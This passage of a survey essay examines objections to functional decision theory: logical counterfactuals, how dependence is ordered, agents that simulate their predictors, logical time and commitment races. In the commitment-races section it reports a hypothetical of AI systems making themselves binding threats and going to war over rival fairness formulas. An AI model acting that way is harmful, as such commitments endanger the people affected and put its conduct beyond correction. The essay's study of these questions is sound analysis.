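MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that imagining such impossible worlds would not help. He says the laws of nature rest on mathematics, so if one sum came out differently, either all of mathematics would be radically different or every statement would be true. The worlds he imagines as a result have no atoms or electrons and contain nothing worth choosing. A defender can answer that the agent should imagine a much smaller change, which affects only what depends on her output, but this is circular because she was imagining the impossible world to find out what depends on her output.

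### The cat-belling argument

jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, doubts that anyone can fill this gap. The title alludes to the fable of the mice who agree to hang a bell on the cat, although none of them can say how. Yudkowsky and Soares at one point call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", while jessicata considers it both difficult and philosophical. The criticism is aimed at the FDT formula specifically, not at timeless or updateless decision theory.

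The argument uses a mathematical theory, T, that can reason about Turing machines, which are idealised computers. T could be Peano arithmetic or the standard axioms of set theory. It has to meet three conditions:

- If a program halts on some input, T proves that it halts.
- If a program returns a certain value on some input, T proves that it returns that value.
- T is consistent.

A *computational logical counterfactual* is a supposition that states or implies something false about whether a program halts or what it returns. An example is "suppose the victim's function outputs 'pay'" when the function actually outputs "refuse".

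T proves that the function outputs "refuse". It also proves that a program returns only one value for a given input, so it proves that the function does not output "pay". Adding "it outputs 'pay'" to T therefore produces a contradiction, from which anything can be derived. Some false suppositions avoid this. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in T will never halt, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove that, so adding the supposition that the program halts does not produce a contradiction. This doesn't help FDT, because an agent's function does return a value.

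We have to give up part of T to get a useful answer, and there are many ways to do so. Suppose the victim's function calculates that refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, and returns the cheaper option. If it returned "pay" because 900 was greater than 1,000, the blackmailer's own sums would change too. If the comparison failed only in the victim's head, the blackmailer's forecast would stay the same, and we would be back with CDT. FDT requires the comparison to fail wherever anyone computes the victim's function and nowhere else. FDT's defenders have a clear reason to want this, but arithmetic gives no reason to prefer it to the other ways of giving up part of T.

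jessicata draws a strong conclusion. Computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, FDT needs them, and so FDT is ill-defined and nobody can adequately formalise it. The post presents this as a personal opinion that goes beyond its more cautious claim, that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed. The cautious claim is hard to dispute, since Yudkowsky and Soares concede most of it. The strong one is less secure, because the failure to find a natural way of weakening T doesn't prove that there isn't one.

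In an earlier online discussion of logical counterfactuals, a commenter objected that the puzzle arises only under very strong assumptions: the world is deterministic, and the agent knows her own source code perfectly and imagines each alternative in complete detail. The commenter added that people consider hypotheses all the time without knowing whether they are possible. The reply was that logical counterfactuals are best motivated under these conditions, since an agent who doesn't know her own program has no obvious reason to consider impossible worlds.

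*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to question whether a simulation needs complete detail. A robot in the asteroid belt guarantees to send pizzas by the shortest route, but one pizza takes an hour to arrive. The customer sues and uses a standard flight simulation to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot answers that a complete simulation of its station, including its own program, could never show a launch on that route. The judge accepts the simpler simulation, which robots also use for planning. A robot that runs the complete simulation sees only its simulated self starting another simulation, and so on until the memory runs out.

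The useful simulation works because it leaves out the robot that decides. Someone sets the launch velocity by hand and calculates the flight, just as a CDT agent intervenes on her act. The parable is therefore a good answer to the view that determinism makes all planning incoherent. It is less helpful for FDT, because an FDT agent has to imagine a situation that includes a predictor's model of her. If the customer had run a copy of the robot's program before ordering, someone would have to specify whether setting the velocity by hand also changes what the copy did.

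### Equivalence without an arrow

Even if we knew how to imagine a different output, we would still need to know what else would be different. With a perfect predictor, "the victim's function outputs 'refuse'" and "the blackmailer forecasts a refusal" are equivalent. That equivalence doesn't determine whether the forecast depends on the output or the output depends on the forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares place the function before both the decision and the prediction, just as they place the sum before both calculators' displays. An online critic of logical causality reverses this order, arguing that what a machine would display for each input determines which function it computes, so the function comes after the machine's behaviour.

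*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a similar puzzle in electronics. The voltage across a resistor equals the current through it multiplied by its resistance. If an engineer connects a device that fixes the current, she will say that the current causes the voltage. If she connects one that fixes the voltage, it is more natural to say that the voltage causes the current. The equation is the same in both cases, and the direction of causation depends on which quantity she can set from outside. Nobody can set the output of a mathematical function from outside in this way.

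A one-way implication doesn't settle the direction of dependence either. In an example from another online discussion, a predictor offers an agent $1,000,000 if the state of the universe a minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now. Someone else will pay her $1,000 for keeping it down. In a deterministic world, the past state implies her act, but her act does not imply that past state, since many others would have led to the same act. A CDT agent keeps her hand down because the past is fixed. The defender who proposed the example says that she should raise it, because her algorithm's output determines this particular fact about the past. In FDT, the past fact therefore depends on the algorithm's output, even though the implication runs from the past to the act.

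### When two systems compute the same function

MacAskill raises a problem that comes before the question of direction, about what makes two physical processes run the same algorithm. His example is an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and none wherever the first shows one. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes and no further fact about which description is right. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then depend on how we read the symbols, and so would FDT's advice.

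He allows that a good theory of physical computation might help. But under most such theories, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects the states of the two, which counts far too many processes as running it. Part of the US economy might match an FDT agent's algorithm under some mapping. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy as well as different contents in box B, although the economy is irrelevant to the agent's choice.

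The same difficulty arises inside a single agent. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* considers a simulated world in which a mathematical quantity is even, though it is really odd. The agent there can do the calculation herself, so the simulation has to falsify her result too. But nobody has a principled way to identify which part of her thinking is that calculation.

*Operationalizing FDT* comes up against a related boundary through the Sleeping Beauty problem. A woman sleeps while someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers an earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she may make a bet that wins her $1 on tails. If she judges the bets from before the toss, she breaks even when she stands to lose $2 on heads:

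0.5 × 2 × $1 = 0.5 × $2

Suppose she instead raises the probability of tails to two thirds because tails involves more wakings, and *also* takes credit for both bets. She will then risk up to $4:

2/3 × 2 × $1 = 1/3 × $4

She has counted the extra waking twice. The post's author expects FDT to have this problem by default, because it credits one decision with what many agents do. The author assumes FDT will need the same patch as EDT, and regrets that this patch requires distinguishing between working through a logical argument internally and using an external calculator. The distinction is awkward for FDT, which began by treating an agent's reasoning and a distant calculator alike whenever they compute the same thing.

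### The sudden switch

Many predictors don't compute anything like the agent's function. In MacAskill's examples, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or she might paint a box green because green is the agent's favourite colour. MacAskill thinks that FDT will treat such forecasts as mere correlations and recommend two-boxing. He also thinks that most realistic predictors work in these ways. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor knew. He concludes that FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory until it has an account of dependence.

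MacAskill then describes a series of cases. In the first, a physical condition like the smoking lesion makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing. In the last, the condition works through another person, who examines it, sees that the agent will one-box and puts the money there. FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. In the cases between, the person only half understands what they are looking at, or doesn't understand it at all. A tiny change somewhere along the series must therefore reverse FDT's advice, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

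A reversal isn't always strange. EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem also reverses when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two options are equally good at that point. The objection is strongest if dependence is all or nothing, because the advantage of one-boxing with a 99% accurate predictor would then jump from −$1,000 to $979,000.

If dependence comes in degrees, the jump disappears. Suppose the predictor models the agent's reasoning with probability *p* and otherwise looks only at her nationality. The advantage of one-boxing is:

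*p* × $979,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $980,000 − $1,000

This rises smoothly and passes zero when *p* is about 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model depends on the agent less strongly than a perfect one, but they don't explain how to measure the strength. A single rough model is also harder to score than a mixture of two clear methods.

### Varying the source code

An agent can avoid impossible worlds by supposing something possible instead. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Such agents could exist, even if they wouldn't follow FDT. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed that the agent follows FDT, and finds no explanation for this.

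Another defender of FDT turns a similar idea into a test. A prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would hold whatever her source code was. We imagine choosing the agent's program before she enters the problem, and ask whether the predictor would forecast her correctly under any program we chose. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people one-box, 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. If we gave a brown-eyed agent a program that two-boxes, the predictor would get her wrong. So the forecast doesn't depend on her, and she should two-box.

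A predictor who watches how the agent behaves in other problems at least partly passes the test, because the agent's program affects that behaviour too. The test's author thought this went beyond Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the predictor needn't know what function the agent computes. A commenter replied that their definition already covers it, because the earlier behaviour came from the same decision procedure.

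The test gives a clear direction because the source code physically comes before the forecast and the act, and helps to cause both. The author embraces this, describing FDT as what happens when someone uses CDT to select source code, and would have preferred to call it "meta-causal". But a causal direction excludes some of the cases FDT was meant to cover. If two women happen to have identical programs, a designer who rewrites one does not change the other, so the correlation between them is lost. Under the test, the women have no reason to cooperate unless their programs have a shared origin, and Barnett's policy-based CDT gives the same result. For the same reason, a calculator built by aliens no longer counts as dependent on the same thing as ours.

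People also don't choose their source code. A commenter pointed out that an agent who chose her code would have to be running some earlier code to make that choice, and so on without end. Another defender of logical decision theories insists that an agent decides only what her fixed algorithm outputs. This avoids the regress but again requires supposing that a fixed algorithm outputs something it doesn't.

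### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues keep the logical arrows but notate them more precisely. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's rule to her act and to the mechanism behind the prediction, which makes the vague "predisposition" node unnecessary.

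If D is her act and D̃ is her rule, EDT conditions on D and CDT intervenes on D, while FDT intervenes on the rule:

E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

The graph also shows why an accurate prediction should depend on the rule instead of the act. With transparent boxes, the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts. If the prediction also depended on her act, the arrows would form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain.

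These graphs make it easy to say which arrows FDT needs, but not to discover them. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that could find CDT's arrows. An agent would gather others similar to herself, assign them acts at random in a way that no predictor could foresee, and record what happened. There is no such experiment for a logical variable, because nobody can make every instance of a program give a different output without changing the program. We can't yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what she needs to know, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem.

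Their treatment of the twins shows that the notation alone doesn't determine an arrow's direction. In the physical graph, shared source code causes both women's rules, and changing one rule leaves the other unchanged. In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the deciding woman's rule to her twin's, though her twin would draw it the other way. In a footnote, they mention that the two rules could instead influence each other, but set this aside because the graph represents one agent's point of view. They also reverse the arrow between act and rule to get the version of FDT that conditions on observations, since in that version choosing an act should logically affect the rule. In each case the modeller chooses the arrow's direction to match the theory.

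An agent may not need to know the direction of logical dependence. She could *condition* on her rule instead of intervening on it, and compare E(U | D̃ = d̃) for different rules. This requires only observed correlations, which are symmetric. MacDermott and colleagues think this "updateless EDT" is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. MacAskill's Scots example may be a better-defined problem on which they differ. If one-boxing rules are more common in Scotland and the predictor looks only at nationality, conditioning on such a rule makes a full box more likely. An agent who doesn't condition on knowing her own nationality would therefore one-box, while FDT would have her two-box.

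### Pragmatic FDT

The defender who compared Bomb to a ransomware attack has also proposed *pragmatic FDT* (2026), in which the agent treats two processes as equivalent only if she can build a translation between them. A translation is a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs under which the processes behave alike. The theory does not try to define when two algorithms are really the same. MacAskill's calculators count as equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign turns the answers of one into those of the other, whatever the sign "really" means. A translation can also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a very low offer but have little else in common.

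The agent decides in four steps:

1. She finds the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility, which serves as her baseline.
2. She searches for probable equivalences between her own decision process and other parts of the world. Exact copies are easy to recognise. In harder cases, she can try to find inputs on which the two processes differ, or check a predictor's record with randomised trials.
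3. For each equivalence, she finds the best policy on the assumption that choosing it also fixes what the other process does. She gives this result the probability *p* that the equivalence is real. With probability 1 − *p*, she assumes that the world ignores her policy, as CDT says.
4. She adopts the best policy she has found if it beats the baseline. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

The US economy no longer causes trouble, because nobody has found a translation between it and an agent's thinking that she could profit from.

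How sure the agent must be of the equivalence varies widely from case to case. Suppose the predictor is perfect if the equivalence is real, and otherwise has treated her as a follower of CDT.

| | CDT baseline | Alternative, if the equivalence is real | Alternative, if it is not | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | One-box: $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.1% |
| The emperor's bear | 25% chance of survival | Stand still: 100% | 0% | 25% |
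| Mechanical blackmail | Lose $1,000 | Refuse: lose nothing | Lose $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The proposal needs to define its baseline more carefully. In the table, a CDT agent expects to find box B empty. But suppose the agent knows that she follows pragmatic FDT and therefore expects to one-box. She will think that the box is probably already full, so CDT's method, which holds the contents fixed, gives two-boxing an expected value of almost $1,001,000. One-boxing no longer beats the baseline, so she two-boxes after all. To avoid this, the baseline has to be what an agent known to follow CDT would get, rather than what this agent would expect to get when she calculates by CDT's method.

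As for the sudden switch, the proposal's author replies that the advice should switch, and more than once. The agent two-boxes against a predictor who looks only at nationality, and usually against a perceptive human, whose insight is real but limited. She one-boxes against a predictor who simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality.

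The verdict on the perceptive human is hard to reconcile with the four steps. If the agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that such a person has accurately read her decision process, she should one-box according to the table. If she two-boxes, MacAskill's complaint applies again, since perceptive people are the most familiar predictors. The procedure also makes the right choice depend on skill, since two agents in the same situation may correctly act differently because only one of them can find the equivalence.

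The equivalence in pragmatic FDT is reversible by definition, so the direction comes from step 3, where the agent assumes that her choice fixes the other process. The proposal partly guards against assuming this too freely. If a gene accompanies two-boxing in 99.9% of cases, the agent should not suppose that her choice controls the gene unless someone has seen it change with people's decisions. Such a test can reveal a direction because the experimenter varies one thing and watches the other. But to test a predictor, the experimenter would have to vary people's decision processes *before* the predictor examined them. A causal decision theorist accepts the direction that this test would find, and denies only that a forecast already made depends on what the agent chooses now. The procedure also does not specify what should happen when the predictor follows it too, finds the same equivalence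 and assumes that her own choice fixes the agent's.

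## Agents and predictors that reason about each other

When an agent and a predictor can each work out what the other will do, neither the decision nor the prediction clearly comes first in logical order. The predictor's forecast depends on the agent's choice, but that choice may depend on the forecast the agent has worked out. In this position, being better at reasoning can leave an agent worse off.

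### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher, who devised the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, described such a case in 2010. Vladimir Slepnev posted it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The boxes are opaque and hold the usual amounts, but the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so he reasons about her in general terms, and he reasons well, but she can reproduce his entire calculation.

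1. Before choosing, she runs his calculation and learns his forecast.
2. She now treats the contents of box B as settled, so she takes both boxes whether it is full or empty.
3. He doesn't need to simulate her to foresee this. He only needs to know that she will find out his forecast and then treat it as settled.
4. So he forecasts two-boxing and leaves box B empty. She works this out, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

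An agent too slow to reproduce the forecast could still treat it as depending on her output, take one box and get $1,000,000.

FDT's treatment of observations doesn't obviously help. Under the formula, the agent doesn't condition on what she sees, but here she has calculated what is in box B rather than seen it. In the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai points out that the early versions of UDT update on logical facts but not on observations. An FDT agent whose graph has an arrow from her output to the forecast will still take one box. But the formula doesn't specify whether she should keep that arrow after working out the forecast without referring to her output.

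*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes Newcomb's problem by making the agent and the predictor programs that search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if it proves that the agent will one-box. The result depends on which program has the stronger axioms. For example, standard set theory can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove the same about set theory.

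| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's proofs | Set theory, up to a fixed length | Arithmetic, any length |
| Predictor's proofs | Arithmetic, any length | Set theory, up to a fixed length |
| What the agent can prove | That the forecast will match its choice | What the forecast is |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Payout | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

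An agent that can prove the forecast will match its choice finds a proof that taking only box B pays $1,000,000 and no proof that any choice pays $1,001,000. An agent that simulates the predictor learns what is in box B but can't prove that the contents match its choice. It would prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 if box B were full, and it proves that taking both pays $1,000 if box B is empty. The predictor has a short proof that this agent takes both boxes either way, so box B is empty.

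So the agent's trouble comes from a lack of trust as well as too much computing power. One commenter suggested that an agent who can't tell whether the predictor's axioms are consistent may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that this agent can prove that one-boxing would pay nothing but not that it would pay $1,000,000.

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem contradicted itself. We work out what the predictor does by assuming that he foresees her choice, and we work out what she does by assuming that his forecast stays the same whatever she chooses. But the actual events are consistent, since he forecasts two-boxing and she two-boxes. The conflict is only in what she imagines would happen if she one-boxed, so this is the problem of counterpossibles again.

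A more reasonable complaint is that the predictor is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. He can follow simple reasoning but not a long simulation, so two agents who would both take one box could get different forecasts because they reached that choice differently. FDT's defenders could exclude the case on these grounds, but they would then also have to exclude most human predictors, who can rarely follow all of anyone's reasoning.

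The agent could also notice in advance that using the forecast would cost her $999,000, and so ignore the forecast. Participants in the early discussions saw that this would work, but in the formal theories they had, an agent could not prove something and then decline to use it.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game from Slepnev, which Soares and Fallenstein also discuss. A human and an agent who can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who understands the agent writes 9. The agent predicts this, and its best reply is to write 1.

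### Logical time

The human in the number game gains because the agent chooses its number in response to hers. Her choice comes first in this sense even if she writes down her 9 an hour after the agent writes its 1.

In 2018, Abram Demski introduced the term *logical time* for this kind of order. A fact comes earlier in logical time if a reasoner works it out sooner. For example, a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the next few moves in her head, sees that she would lose, and moves something else. The game she imagined comes before the real one in logical time, although it never took place. In a simple model, a program proves theorems in order, shortest proofs first, and the logical time of a fact is when the program proves it.

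Logical time differs from the logical order that FDT uses, in which one fact can depend on another even if nobody has worked out either. Logical time also varies between reasoners. The orders differ when a strong agent faces a weak predictor.

| Way of ordering | What comes first |
|---|---|
| The clock | The forecast, because he made it before she chose |
| The dependence graph | Her function's output, because the forecast tracks it |
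| Logical time for the agent | The forecast, because she works it out before she chooses |
| Logical time for the predictor | Her choice, because he works it out before he makes his forecast |

The last two rows form a loop. Demski describes how this misleads an agent with weak axioms. The agent finds that the predictor's calculation is short, concludes that it comes before her own choice, and treats it as beyond her influence. An outsider can see that agents who acted as though they controlled the prediction would do better.

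The possibility of error weakens the circular dependence between agent and predictor. A predictor who doesn't run the agent's whole computation may be wrong about her, so her actual choice always adds a little information to his forecast. Demski offers logical time only as an informal aid to intuition, and says it adds nothing formal to an account of logical dependence. But it does help explain why people who predict each other sometimes want to go last and sometimes first. A player needs to be later than her opponent to forecast him, and earlier to make him adapt to her.

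### Threateners who commit first

Under FDT, a victim should pay a blackmailer who threatens everybody, provided the demand is smaller than the damage. That gives a blackmailer a reason to become someone who threatens everybody. It also gives the victim a reason to decide in advance to refuse every blackmailer, before learning which kind he faces.

Suppose the demand is $400,000, and carrying out the threat would cost each of them $1,000,000.

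| | He refuses everyone | He pays only if threats come regardless of his response |
|---|---|---|
| **She threatens everyone** | Each loses $1,000,000 | She gains $400,000 and he loses $400,000 |
| **She threatens only people who would pay her** | No threat | No threat |

If she fixes her policy first and he adapts to it, he pays and she gets $400,000. If he fixes his policy first and she adapts, she leaves him alone. If each fixes a policy without considering the other's, both can lose $1,000,000.

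Suppose she thinks there is a chance *p* that he has already committed to refusing everyone. Threatening everyone is worth (1 − *p*) × $400,000 − *p* × $1,000,000 to her on average, so she should do it if *p* is below about 28.6%. Suppose he thinks there is a chance *q* that she has already committed to threatening everyone. Committing to refusal costs him *q* × $1,000,000 on average. If he doesn't commit, she will eventually threaten him and he will lose $400,000, so he should commit if *q* is below 40%. If *p* and *q* are both 20%, both commit and each loses $1,000,000, even though each calculated correctly from their own estimate.

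In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this difficulty is general. Kokotajlo considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, and not about whether someone's past malice produced their options. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

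By "first" Kokotajlo means earlier in an agent's own thinking, not earlier by the clock. Each agent learns about the other as she thinks, and gives in to whatever commitments she has learned about so far. She therefore wants to commit before she has learned much, and so before she has thought much. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another formula for a fair division. When they meet many years later, they go to war over the difference.

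Kokotajlo answers the objection that such capable systems would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments by arguing that the pressure to commit early acts on them before they are so capable. Each system gains by committing sooner, even though they would do better as a group if they learned more first. To the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, Kokotajlo replies that a program could bind itself much more firmly than a person can by changing its code, and that other agents able to read the code would believe the commitment. The post describes its claims as strong but weakly held, though Kokotajlo added in 2020 that the problem was among the most important to think about. Kokotajlo had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have been unable to make the resolution binding.

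A defender of FDT can reply without assuming that the victim commits first. If the blackmailer chose to threaten everyone because she worked out that people would then pay, her policy depends on theirs. A victim who would refuse even a blackmailer with this policy gives her no reason to choose it. In the comments on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), one participant made this argument about Chicken. A UDT agent should swerve for a driver who has always been mad, but not for a clever driver who made himself mad in order to exploit UDT agents. Since the agent would crash into the clever driver, his plan is a bad one, and he never adopts it.

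Another participant answered by asking whether you would swerve when playing chicken against a UDT agent that has vastly more computing power than you and will simulate whatever you decide. This participant wouldn't, because the agent will discover that you are going straight and conclude that swerving is its best act. To deter you, the agent would have to work out that you will go straight and then not treat this as settled. UDT doesn't tell it to do that, because it has calculated your decision rather than observed it. The reply therefore works only if an agent can decline to update on logical facts.

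Other proposals aim to make races less harmful rather than to win them. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* recommended that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the scheme could prevent a disaster when both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, as when one player in the number game insists on 5 and the other on 6.

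Another suggestion is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Each side then sees what the others have done and either confirms or withdraws its commitment. This creates a new race to confirm first, and it works only among agents who have adopted the protocol.

An agent could also choose how to respond to others based on the behavior her responses reward. If she always swerves when she works out that a driver will go straight, other drivers gain by becoming people who obviously go straight. She could instead be most generous to drivers who obviously aim at a fair outcome, so that they gain by aiming at one. This idea is attractive, but it depends on both sides having similar notions of fairness, and Kokotajlo's AI systems went to war because their notions of fairness differed.

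### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The logical version of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because the twentieth decimal digit of pi is 6, an even number. If the digit were odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000, but only to an agent who would hand over the $100 if the digit were even.

An agent who hasn't worked out the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her, as it was with the coin. Once she has calculated the digit, she knows that it is even and could never have been odd. Should she ignore the digit, as an FDT agent ignores the result of the coin flip?

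If she should pay, it is hard to say in which other cases she should. Suppose the predictor tells her that he would have paid if 6288 + 1048 had been odd. Few people will think that she owes him $100 because the sum is even, though there may have been a moment when she hadn't yet noticed that it was. It also matters how he picked his question. He could look up the digits of pi and ask about one that happens to be even. She should then refuse to pay him, just as she should refuse the trickster who kept tossing his coin until it landed tails.

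*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes drawing the line by limiting how long the agent thinks before choosing a policy. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them and improves those probabilities as it runs. If the inductor will run for *n* steps, the agent chooses her policy after *f*(*n*) steps, a number much smaller than *n*. For example, if *f*(*n*) is the natural logarithm of *n*, an agent whose inductor runs for a million steps chooses after about 14. The policy specifies how she will respond to whatever the inductor computes later.

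In the mugging, the agent comes to choose the policy of paying as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in *f*(*n*) steps. In agent simulates predictor, she does well if she chooses her policy early enough for the weaker predictor to work out what it is. His forecast then depends on her policy, so she chooses to one-box and sticks to that after she learns the forecast. If he fills the box whenever he is at least 95% sure that she will one-box, she can do slightly better by one-boxing just over 95% of the time and taking both boxes otherwise, which averages about $1,000,050.

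The method can extend to facts that an agent would normally never question. Demski imagines a programmer who examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants them if it chose its policy before working out that it exists, but it may not if its creator gave it that fact at the start.

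Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" because it provides no guidance on how quickly *f* should grow. If the agent chooses too late, she already knows the digit, but if she chooses too early, she knows so little that she may choose foolishly. To pay when the digit is easier to calculate, she has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Martín Soto, who has also worked on the problem, later commented that there is no general solution to how much an agent should update on before choosing. An agent who knew exactly which facts to ignore would already have thought about them, unless she had been lucky in her starting beliefs.

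*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* more directly considers what would have happened if the agent had followed a different strategy. This requires a trustworthy method for logical counterfactuals, which FDT also lacks.

### What an agent should treat as past

Every agent needs some arithmetic to compare policies, so she must treat some mathematical facts as logically past. But one participant in the discussion of the emperor's bear warned that others can exploit whatever she treats as past. In the number game, for example, the human wrote 9 because the agent would treat that number as settled.

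Demski's 2019 post describes an agent that tries to treat as few things as possible as already past. Choosing a policy earlier always looks better to the agent, as long as one of the policies is to wait and decide later. It wants everyone else to react to its rules, but it also wants to understand in detail how they will react. If two such agents meet, they compete "to make the most uninformed decision". Each has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an act, and has less time to do it. They also can't easily cooperate from behind their veils of ignorance, because neither knows what the other is ignorant of.

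Agents might instead learn about each other by imagining many rounds of the same game. This could lead them to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once, since each can imagine the other retaliating. But imagining more rounds doesn't ensure a good outcome, because almost any pattern of play can be stable in a repeated game, including very bad ones. Demski concludes that it still seems right not to update on observations, but that it doesn't seem right not to update on logic, and is uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

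Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes the difficulty as a trade-off. An agent whose acts depend on what she learns about others can respond well to them, but they can sometimes exploit her. She has to decide in advance how much to let what she learns affect her acts, based on her starting beliefs. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently and may clash, as the blackmailer and her victim did when each thought the other had probably not committed.

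Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she responds to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed with this definition of updatelessness, and replied that the trade-off is about whether to let an act depend on the information, not whether to acquire it. That seems correct, because knowing the forecast only harms the agent who simulates her predictor if she acts on it.

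They also disagree about whether much greater intelligence would solve the problem. According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems would find a way to coordinate. Soto compares coordination to beating a copy of oneself at Go. Becoming a better player makes it easier to beat a human but not the copy, and agents who get better at cooperating may likewise get better at cheating each other.

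One commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise, in which an agent updates on what she calculates but not on what she observes. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. She would still refuse the blackmailer who chose her as someone likely to pay, take only one of two transparent boxes, and pay the counterfactual mugger who used a coin. But she would take both boxes in agent simulates predictor, settle for 1 in the number game, and refuse the mugger who used pi. The commenter accepts these losses because such cases are probably rare, and suggests that an agent who expected them could bind herself in advance.

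Soto has several doubts about this. Philosophers have long questioned whether there is a sharp line between logical and empirical information. An agent who reads a sum off a calculator, for example, has observed something, but she would have learned the same fact by doing the sum herself. Logical muggings may be rare, but bargaining could often have the same structure. The agent can't escape the problem by binding herself either, because she has to choose what to bind herself to before she has thought much about it. If other agents don't adopt the same restraint, they may exploit her. The commenter was prepared to accept some exploitation in exchange for a theory under which agents don't do worse by thinking more. That position is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the theory always does best.

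More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Coherent Care* argues for UDT over CDT and EDT but deliberately allows some kinds of updating. In the 2026 discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai wrote that progress in decision theory had largely stalled. A commenter there pointed to Soto's 2023 draft, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which has an appendix on why it seems impossible to treat worlds with different mathematics as real.

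The author of the 2026 post suggested avoiding such worlds by treating the digit of pi as something the agent may have got wrong. Perhaps the digit is really odd, and the agent who believes it is even exists only in the predictor's forecast. Paying would then earn her real counterpart $10,000. If she thinks there is a 1% chance of this, paying is worth:

0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1

So she should pay if her doubt is above about 0.99%. This account justifies paying without appealing to impossible worlds, but only for an agent who is unsure of her arithmetic. Someone who has checked the twentieth digit in three reference books has far less than 0.99% doubt, so on this account she should keep her $100.
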